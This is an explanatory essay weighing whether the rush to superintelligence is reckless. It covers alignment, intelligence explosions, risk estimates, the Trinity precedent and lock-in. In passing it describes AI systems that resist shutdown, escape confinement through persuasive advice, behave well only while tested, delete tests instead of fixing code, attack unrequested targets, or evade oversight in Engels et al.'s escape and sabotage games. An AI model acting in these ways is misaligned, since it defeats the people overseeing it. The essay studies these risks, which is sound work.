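# Is the rush to superintelligence reckless, and what would a responsible pace be?

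## What is being rushed, and who says so?

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a set of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying to, including Meta, whose AI division is called Superintelligence Labs. In late 2026 the head of that division, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of such a system. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, collected the replies. Two members of Congress wanted superintelligence banned, the head of a safety start-up wanted a temporary worldwide pause, and a Berkeley statistician pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

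People who call the present course a rush mean that companies are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone can make them safe or the public can decide what they are for. The worry is old, but newcomers can misunderstand it because people on different sides use the same words for different things.

### The vocabulary

A system would be superintelligent if it outdid the best living people at mathematics, drug design, law, military planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set a stricter standard, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He admitted that any such ranking treats intelligence as one thing that can be compared across minds, which a critic may deny. For his argument,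 he judged systems by their behaviour alone. A machine that produces superhuman physics and strategy would change the world whether or not it is conscious.

Most AI systems now in use are *models*, programs that a company trains on vast amounts of text and other data. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. A warehouse of chips working on a single model for months supplies far more compute than a laptop does. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability so far. Claude Mythos Preview, from the company Anthropic, was a frontier model in the first half of 2026, but it stops being one as newer models overtake it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to more than a decade of evidence that general ability rises predictably with compute, which is why companies spend so heavily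 on chips.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successor. In the partial form, engineers have a model write much of the code for its successor and then check that code. Amodei says models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. In the *full* form, AI systems choose the experiments, run them, judge the results and train the successor with no human taking part.

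If that loop ran quickly, it could produce an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. For example, a laboratory's AI researchers might take a year to build better AI researchers, which might then take six months to build even better ones. Chalmers argued in steps that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on the last step, from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one than people could. Since people designed that machine, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

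Chalmers added a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. The steps hold only if nothing keeps intelligent beings from using their abilities, and his list of possible obstacles includes disaster, lack of inclination and active prevention. The argument would therefore still be sound if people decided not to build superintelligence.

He also described a companion idea, the speed explosion, where the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on those processors take over the design. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, the next three. The total is

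2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

however many doublings follow. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers noted, and he drew only the weaker conclusion that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. Even that depends on each doubling needing the same two years of thought. If every doubling took more than twice the work of the one before, the calendar gaps would lengthen and there would be no explosion at all.

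The *singularity* is the point after which superintelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for people today to foresee. Many writers, including Chalmers, use the word for the intelligence explosion itself, which is a process rather than a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that fellow science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had once been able to place the unknowable future millions of years ahead, but now kept reaching it within a few decades.

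*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. If asked to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned system repairs the fault, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, for instance because a system has copied itself to computers that its operators cannot reach. The two problems are separate, and a misaligned system that people can still switch off causes a nuisance or, at worst, an accident they can end. The main worry in most of the literature is a misaligned system that people cannot switch off.

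### Two meanings of "AI dominance"

Politicians who talk about "AI dominance" usually mean that one country, or its companies, should use AI to dominate the others. Researchers who worry about loss of control use the same phrase to mean that AI systems, not people, hold the decisive power. It is clearer to reserve the phrase for the second meaning and describe the first in full.

When people use AI to dominate others, a smaller group of people remains in charge, whereas when AI itself dominates, even generals and company heads lose the power to decide. Amodei gives two examples of the first kind. One is a fully automated drone army, which could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. The other is surveillance systems that infer the most private details of every citizen's life from publicly available information.

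*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length an early passage that considers both concentrated power and loss of human control. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw merit in the passage. Kaczynski imagined that machines could do everything better than people and saw two possible outcomes. If people kept control, it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. Otherwise, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without either deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for humans, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

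That is drift, whereas a *handover* is a deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems. In his 2026 warning, Wang used the word for something society should not accept. Either could lead to a *lock-in*, an outcome that later generations cannot reverse.

People racing to dominate one another with AI may end up dominated by it. If two rival states use AI in military command, the one that waits for an officer to approve each decision reacts more slowly, so each is tempted to drop the approval, and does, to stay ahead of the other. Vinge saw the same pressure in the design of the machines. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the dangerous version. I. J. Good, the British statistician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion,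 feared that several such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations (Good, 1962).

This outcome is not certain, because it follows only if human approval slows a system down and restrictions make it less capable. If the well-controlled system were also the more useful one, competition would favor control.

### Good, Vinge and Joy

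Storytellers imagined machines that build ever cleverer machines before electronic computers existed; Chalmers mentions a 1932 short story by John Campbell. People who worked on the early computers later took up the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas and arguments, quotes a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage "to take control". Good had worked with Turing as a code-breaker during the Second World War. His IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) described an "explosion" of machines designing better machines. He said it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", an idea that became known as alignment decades later.

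Good's widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) appeared six years later and began with a plea for haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, attributes this urgency to Good's belief that only better thinking could solve the problems he saw around him, including the nuclear arms race. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better ones. An intelligence explosion would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

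But the sentence goes on to say that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that quotations almost always leave this condition out, and Chalmers's quotation does stop just before it. Without the condition, Good's promise seems unconditional. The condition is also strange to rely on, because people would have to trust the machine's advice before they knew how to control it.

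Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which counts against his forecasting but doesn't test his idea of an intelligence explosion. According to Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, he later changed his mind about it.

Vinge presented a darker version of the idea in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also said it might never come. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, 1993 hardware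 could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

But Vinge held that if the singularity could happen, it would. Even governments in deadly fear of it could not stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban on such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that locking the machine up would work. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you shut you in a house, he argued, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought people could only influence the starting conditions. He had hoped that strengthening human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, but he conceded at the end that he could not show it was.

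Vinge based his case against bans on an inference about competition, and the only ban he mentioned came from fiction. Unlike Vinge, Joy examined a real attempt to give up a dangerous technology.

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay in the magazine *Wired* covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the construction of devices from individual molecules) as well as intelligent robots. He thought all three had self-replication in common. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism can copy itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to create the new dangers. He rejected technical shields as too slow to build and about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only alternative he saw was *relinquishment*, which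 meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and with it the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. It shows that a powerful state can give up a whole class of technology, but it is a weaker guide to AI, for reasons Joy himself gave. The United States had concluded that it would be safer without the weapons, which others could copy cheaply, and they had no large commercial market. Companies were developing the technologies he feared in pursuit of large profits, and there was no clear line between peaceful and military uses. Checking that everyone had stopped would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He thought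 the problem was difficult but solvable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, answered that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### Who wants what in late 2026

The argument has since moved from essays into legislatures and company boardrooms, and four positions now cover most of it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a *prohibition* on building superintelligence. Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who criticised Wang, wants a long delay. He would stop the training of new frontier models immediately and let society adapt and deliberate. He doesn't say how long this should last, but it would almost certainly take years. In September, Dario Amodei endorsed *pacing*, a slower rise in capability that leaves time for safety work and oversight. President Donald Trump wants no slowdown,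 and the Associated Press reported that he vowed in September never to "stifle" AI.

Some people reject the premise shared by all four. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming. She thinks the danger is authoritarians having AI.

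## What exactly is the argument that the present course is reckless?

Calling AI companies reckless is a stronger charge than calling them hasty or careless. Recklessness has a settled definition in criminal law, which makes clear what a critic would have to prove.

### The legal test

The *Model Penal Code* is a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause harm of the kind at issue. His disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The Illinois General Assembly adopted most of this wording in *720 ILCS 5/4-6*, but its standard is how a reasonable person would behave.

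A negligent person is unaware of a risk he should have noticed. A driver who sees the red light and gambles that the junction is empty is reckless, while one who misses the light because he is looking at his phone is negligent. Hawaii's legislature followed the same template, and its *Commentary on §702-206* ranks negligence as the least blameworthy of the four guilty states of mind because the negligent person did not know what he was doing.

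Knowingly running a large risk is not always reckless. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Code's chief drafter on a surgeon who reasonably thinks a patient has no safer chance, and so performs an operation that will very probably be fatal. A jury must weigh the size and kind of risk, the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. The drafter admitted that no formula settles the matter, and in the end the jury must decide whether to condemn what the person did.

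Critics of AI companies borrow this test as a moral standard, and a company could fail it without having committed any crime.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The people building frontier models know that their work could end in catastrophe.
2. The risk is substantial.
3. It falls on people who have not agreed to it.
4. The harm could not be undone.
5. Precautions exist that the builders are not taking.
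6. The benefits do not justify leaving those precautions out.

If all six premises are true, the builders are consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is the legal definition of recklessness. That definition does not mention consent or permanence. The lack of consent and the permanence of the harm make the conduct worse, but the argument could still hold in a weaker form without them. It would fail if the builders did not know about the risk, if the risk were trivial, or if they had already taken every reasonable precaution. The premises also treat "the builders" as one person, and whether a group can be reckless is a separate question.

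### Do the builders know?

Some heads of AI companies have warned of the dangers in writing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a dilemma the company has faced since its founding. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". In an earlier essay, reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in January 2026, Amodei called AI such a glittering prize that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it at all, and he named AI companies themselves as a source of danger. In 2023 he and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

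Amodei presents Anthropic as having looked for a middle way, not as having been reckless. But he calls building *too fast* reckless, and he writes that companies must now slow down, which implies that the pace in September 2026 was too fast. Together, those two statements come close to the critics' conclusion, though he doesn't draw it himself.

A defender of the companies can answer that people who study a risk and spend heavily on reducing it are hardly disregarding it. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to safety. This is a fair point, but worry alone doesn't excuse the companies, just as fear doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light. Whether they disregard the risk therefore depends on whether their precautions are adequate.

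Some people also suspect, as Amodei mentions, that such warnings are hype. If so, company heads don't believe what they write and are not consciously disregarding a risk. Neither is a builder who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible. He is at worst negligent, and only if a reasonable person would have seen the danger. The charge of recklessness is therefore strongest against the executives who have warned the public most.

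In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, because the bomb's power so far exceeds their maturity. A sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. But Bostrom imagined many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult, so he thought there was almost no chance that all of them would put it down.

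Comparing AI developers to small children with a bomb accuses them of immaturity rather than recklessness, because a small child doesn't understand what a bomb does and so can't consciously disregard the danger. The comparison captures the absence of anyone in charge, but it fits poorly for executives who have published long essays about the danger.

### How large is the risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will almost certainly die. Their argument has five steps. First, engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's output scores well, rather than writing aims into it, and nobody can reliably read its aims off those numbers. Second, aims that arise this way can look right in training and diverge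 later, much as evolution selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. Third, a superintelligence whose aims had diverged would seek resources and resist being switched off, so people would be in its way. Fourth, it would win the conflict. Fifth, nobody could learn from the mistake, because the first failure would kill everyone.

Some other estimates are far lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk of losing control near zero, and that Amodei put it at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023. It also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks the risk is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit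 percentages, without giving an exact number.

Part of the spread arises because moderate differences over each of the five steps multiply into much larger differences over the conclusion. If someone gives each step a 95 per cent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 77 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 17 per cent, and at 30 per cent, it is about 0.2 per cent. These figures are not estimates of the total risk, because they leave out every other route to disaster.

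People also use the same name for different events when they estimate the risk. Engels and colleagues are concerned with AI escaping human control, Häggström with the death of everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares with what follows once a superintelligence exists. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks some of the disagreement arises because many people find a rogue machine implausible and so dismiss the whole danger. In *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal*, he argues that the main threat is the power that superintelligence would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to create.

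None of these figures rests on a record of past cases. Engels and colleagues cite two American safety limits for comparison: a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for aircraft, and less than a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Aviation regulators can check their figure against millions of hours of flight. Nobody has run a superintelligence, so an estimate of "15 per cent" reflects how convincing one person finds an argument. Readers can use such an estimate to check whether that person's actions fit their beliefs, but it isn't a measured rate like that of plane crashes, and its second digit isn't meaningful.

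A rough number may be enough to support the charge of recklessness, though. If a sceptic put the chance of losing control at one in a thousand per year, that would still be ten times the reactor limit, and the accident would be far worse. Häggström concludes that companies should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model. He accepts that this demand has limits, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of causing a global disaster. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge harms. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and he gives that figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive.

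The strongest challenge to the argument is about timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI firms are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity, and that researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks. If that is right, present work may be harmless even though some later step would be reckless. The events of summer 2026 make that assessment harder to rely on. In the attack on the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could seize much of the internet. His forecast may be wrong, but he builds such systems and thinks the danger could be only months away.

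### Consent, permanence, precautions and benefits

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The driver asks first, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering. Häggström also explains why medical consent is a poor model here. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto some people would bear risks they had refused. He wants democratic consent instead, which also raises questions.

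Extinction is irreversible, and losing the ability to shut down an AI system may be too. But most AI failures so far have been repairable, and optimists expect small accidents to teach engineers how to prevent large ones. That works only if the small accidents come first and companies act on them. Nobody knows how capable AI must become before a mistake can't be corrected.

Amodei has proposed several precautions, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards among companies and limits on the rate of progress. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the industry has been leaving out a precaution that works. Häggström adds that the tests companies rely on can't show that a model is safe, because no finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model clever enough to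 recognise a test can behave well until it ends. He points out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the company called in its own report for more research into whether such models could copy themselves and gather resources.

Companies can reply that they can't take some precautions on their own. Amodei says that agreements to limit progress raise legal difficulties and need government support. That excuse doesn't apply to outside evaluation, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else, though only in September 2026. Amodei also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. If he is right, the failure to slow down became serious only recently. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this defence, because they think nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

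The surgeon's gamble is justified because the patient has no safer chance, so whether AI's benefits justify a similar gamble depends on whether humanity has one. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But as Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, the choice need not be now or never. If a slower course would bring the same cures later, only the benefits lost by waiting count in favour of haste.

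The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying this limit, which Aaronson calls his Faust parameter, to each model separately. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance that humanity had survived would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

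### The Trinity calculation

According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner, wants AI companies to calculate the chance of the worst outcome, as the atomic bomb's designers did before their first test.

The physicist Hans Bethe described the original episode in a 1991 interview with John Horgan, who recounts it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. About eight physicists were working in Berkeley in 1942 when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, and each burning region ignited the next, the fire might spread round the planet. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was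 extremely unlikely, and Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski work on the problem. At the Trinity test of the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, Bethe's only worry was that a component he had helped to design would fail.

The famous risk limit is much less certain. It comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. In Horgan's account, Compton had calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* instead gives three in a million as the limit below which he would let the project proceed. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, about ninety times Horgan's figure. The Nautilus article also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost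 word for word. Soon after the war, Time magazine reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He later said that it was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probability.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in report LA-602. They compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Where the facts were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. According to the abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses still always exceeded the gains. The three physicists nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström takes this as a doubt that the project overrode at Trinity, but the report was written in 1946, a year after the test. A letter that Teller sent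 to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 is better evidence of doubt. Teller thought the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations.

On this evidence the physicists were not reckless about the atmosphere, because they investigated the danger and went ahead once they were satisfied that it wasn't real. Tegmark wants AI companies to meet the same standard. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He estimates a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

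Engels and colleagues, with Tegmark among them, named the probability that superintelligence escapes human control the *Compton constant* and tried out a method that might one day estimate it. They set language models against one another in four games. In each, one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They then scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which an overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

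1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Next they modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a final system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0 per cent in a search for sabotaged computer code, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 per cent in a debate before a judge. The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

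These odds are poor, but they are not yet a Compton constant. The researchers told the models to defeat oversight, so the games can't measure how likely a real system is to try. The games were also simple, and the researchers call the work a small first step.

The comparison with Trinity fails here. Konopinski and his colleagues understood the physics of heat and nuclei well enough to find a margin of safety even under worst-case assumptions. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's goals or behavior. Unlike nitrogen, a model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. And even good physicists with good theories make mistakes. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15.

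Trinity also put its question once, whereas AI companies keep building stronger systems. If each new system carries the same independent risk *p* of permanent loss of control, and one arrives every *τ* years, Engels and colleagues calculate that the chance of still being in control falls to half after

*τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*) years.

With a 10 per cent risk and a new system each year, that is about six and a half years, or thirteen with a new system every two years. Real risks would change from one system to the next. The longer interval would help more if researchers used it to reduce *p*.

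## Would haste still be wrong if the systems were safe?

Suppose engineers solved alignment tomorrow and every superintelligence did exactly what its makers intended. Most of the case for calling the rush reckless would no longer hold, because it depends on the chance of losing control. There would still be a reason to go slowly, because nobody has settled what people should ask such a system to do, who should give it orders, or how many decisions they should leave to it.

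Better alignment can't settle these questions, because an obedient machine leaves them to whoever commands it. If a government told a superintelligence to end poverty, the machine could raise wages, redistribute land or discourage poor people from having children, and somebody would have to choose. A bad choice made with superintelligence might last far longer than one made in ordinary politics, where voters or rebels can undo it.

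### How an outcome becomes permanent

A lock-in could make a set of values or a distribution of power permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes several technologies that could produce one. Most would weaken something that has brought down regimes before.

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert them. A ruler with an army and civil service of loyal AI systems would need hardly anyone. Regimes also change as one generation of officials replaces another. A regime could prevent this by copying the values of its AI officials exactly, much as constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy the text unchanged. Surveillance and automated lie detection could expose dissidents before they organised. Advances in neuroscience might even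 let believers alter their own minds, and then their children's, so that they never doubted again.

The only rivals left would be foreign, and they might disappear too. If economic growth keeps accelerating, a country with a small lead pulls further ahead even if every other country follows the same path a little later. One country could end up stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two nations that program their automated armies to obey a treaty. Neither side could cheat, but the treaty might still bind them after both regretted it.

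Sceptics think people overstate the danger of lock-in, and history supports them. Nazi leaders spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. Christians have copied the same scriptures for centuries and still split over what they mean. A machine with fixed values would also have to apply them to situations its makers never imagined, and the results might surprise everyone. These are good reasons to doubt any forecast of a regime that lasts for ever, though a lock-in of two hundred years would still be bad for the people living under it. They are less reassuring about the technologies, because past regimes fell to rivals, deserters and dissidents, and the technologies would remove such opposition.

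### A century of change in ten years

Several of these technologies could arrive close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

They start with human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025 they estimated that running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year, while the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Once AI systems did as much research as people, they would account for most of the growth in total research.

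Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working side by side partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, the paper's model requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade, nearly doubling each year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, where training runs can no longer grow, research effort increases fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold (5¹⁰) over ten years.

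MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research takes more than thinking, since drug trials take time however clever their designers are. To allow for such delays, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which their conservative scenario still exceeds easily. But that allowance is a guess, and it is the weakest part of their forecast. If physical experiments hold up most fields, more thinking will add little. Progress would then be uneven, with mathematics and software advancing much faster than medicine. That is little comfort to anyone worried about lock-in, because surveillance software needs few slow experiments, though robot armies would still need factories.

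To illustrate such a decade, the paper compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years starting in 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

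Faster technological progress would be a problem because not everything would speed up with it. People would still think at their usual speed, and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An obvious reply is to ask the superintelligence for help. If it is aligned and wiser than any committee, people could leave the hard decisions to it. The paper accepts that AI advisers would help a good deal, but gives two reasons why some decisions can't wait for them. New weapons, or an attempt to seize power with AI, could arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. Other measures work only if people adopt them early. Among these are:

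- agreements to share power after the arrival of advanced AI
- the spreading of data centres and chip production across democratic countries
- the reform of institutions that change slowly
- early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space

Power-sharing is the clearest case. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, every country has a reason to accept a deal that protects the losers, but a country that has already won has little reason to sign one.

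The paper recommends preparing, and it doesn't claim that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. Still, every preparation it lists takes time, which a slower pace would provide.

### The first future or the best one

Another argument for going slowly doesn't require any forecast about decades of progress. Even if there were no risk of extinction, many different futures with AI would be possible, and the first systems would shape the ones that followed. Later events would probably go differently if the first machines with human-level ability were copies of human brains rather than language models. By going slowly, developers could compare several possible futures instead of taking the first one within reach.

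Sceptics question how slowing down would produce better choices, and some say the history of technology shows no trade-off between speed and good results. Defenders of a slower pace answer that more time lets people consider more options, and that first designs are rarely the best. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use even though its layout reflects the constraints of early typewriters. Speed does little harm with most inventions because society can correct mistakes along the way. If AI allows less correction, getting the direction right at the start matters more. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely lock-in is. Delay could also make lock-in more likely, because a body strong enough to hold back the whole world might not give up its power.

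A thought experiment set in 1492 illustrates the danger of fixed values. Columbus brings the Spanish court plans from an alien source for a superintelligence that will carry out its makers' ethics perfectly. You are the king or queen, but you remember the twenty-first century. You know that your court is expelling the Jews and persecuting people for heresy, and that conquest and slavery lie ahead in the Americas. You would surely refuse to pay for the machine, and its perfect alignment would make you more certain. Our descendants may look back on us the same way, perhaps because of how we treat farm animals.

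The example is slightly loaded, because it assumes that carrying out a society's ethics means carrying out its current opinions. A better-designed machine might have asked the Spanish court to defend its beliefs, or pointed out facts the court had ignored. But its makers would then have had to decide how far it could depart from their wishes, and an obedient machine leaves that decision to them. The example also doesn't prove that waiting improves anyone's morals. Five centuries of argument, revolt and bloodshed came between that court and modern ideas of human rights, and a society that merely paused would have learned much less.

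### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested what people might do with the time. He divided humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reach what he calls existential security, which means they have reduced the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and can keep it there. In the second, the long reflection, they work out what kind of future would be best. They pursue that future only in the third. Ord wanted people to be confident enough about the general direction before taking each irreversible step, but he didn't expect everyone to finish the philosophy before doing anything else.

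In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubted that the world would ever hold a full long reflection, but thought it could get closer to one by preserving many cultures and political systems and letting people move between them.

Many readers consider the long reflection unworkable. States and companies would have to forgo enormous advantages while philosophers debated, and a single defector could spoil the arrangement. The economist Robin Hanson objected that stopping defectors would take something like a world government, and that people who had lived under it for generations might never give it up. The guardians of the reflection would then have locked in their own values while trying to keep the choice of values open. MacAskill recognised a version of this problem, which he called the lock-in paradox, in which a society may need to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more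 thorough lock-in.

The idea also seems to assume that people who reflect for long enough will agree, and they may not. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and better arguments have often produced more positions. If reflection ends in several incompatible answers, someone must still choose among them or divide the future between them. A defender could accept less than agreement, since a long discussion might at least rule out some terrible options and show which compromises most people could live with. But that makes the long reflection a kind of negotiation, so it matters who takes part.

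### The dispute over handover

In November 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over how much to leave to machines. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a post by Alexandr Wang. Besides warning about loss of control, Wang expected AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor. He called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that people can choose only whether it is safe. In a second post, he defended Meta's record, writing that it had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg had urged all companies to use most of their compute for customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

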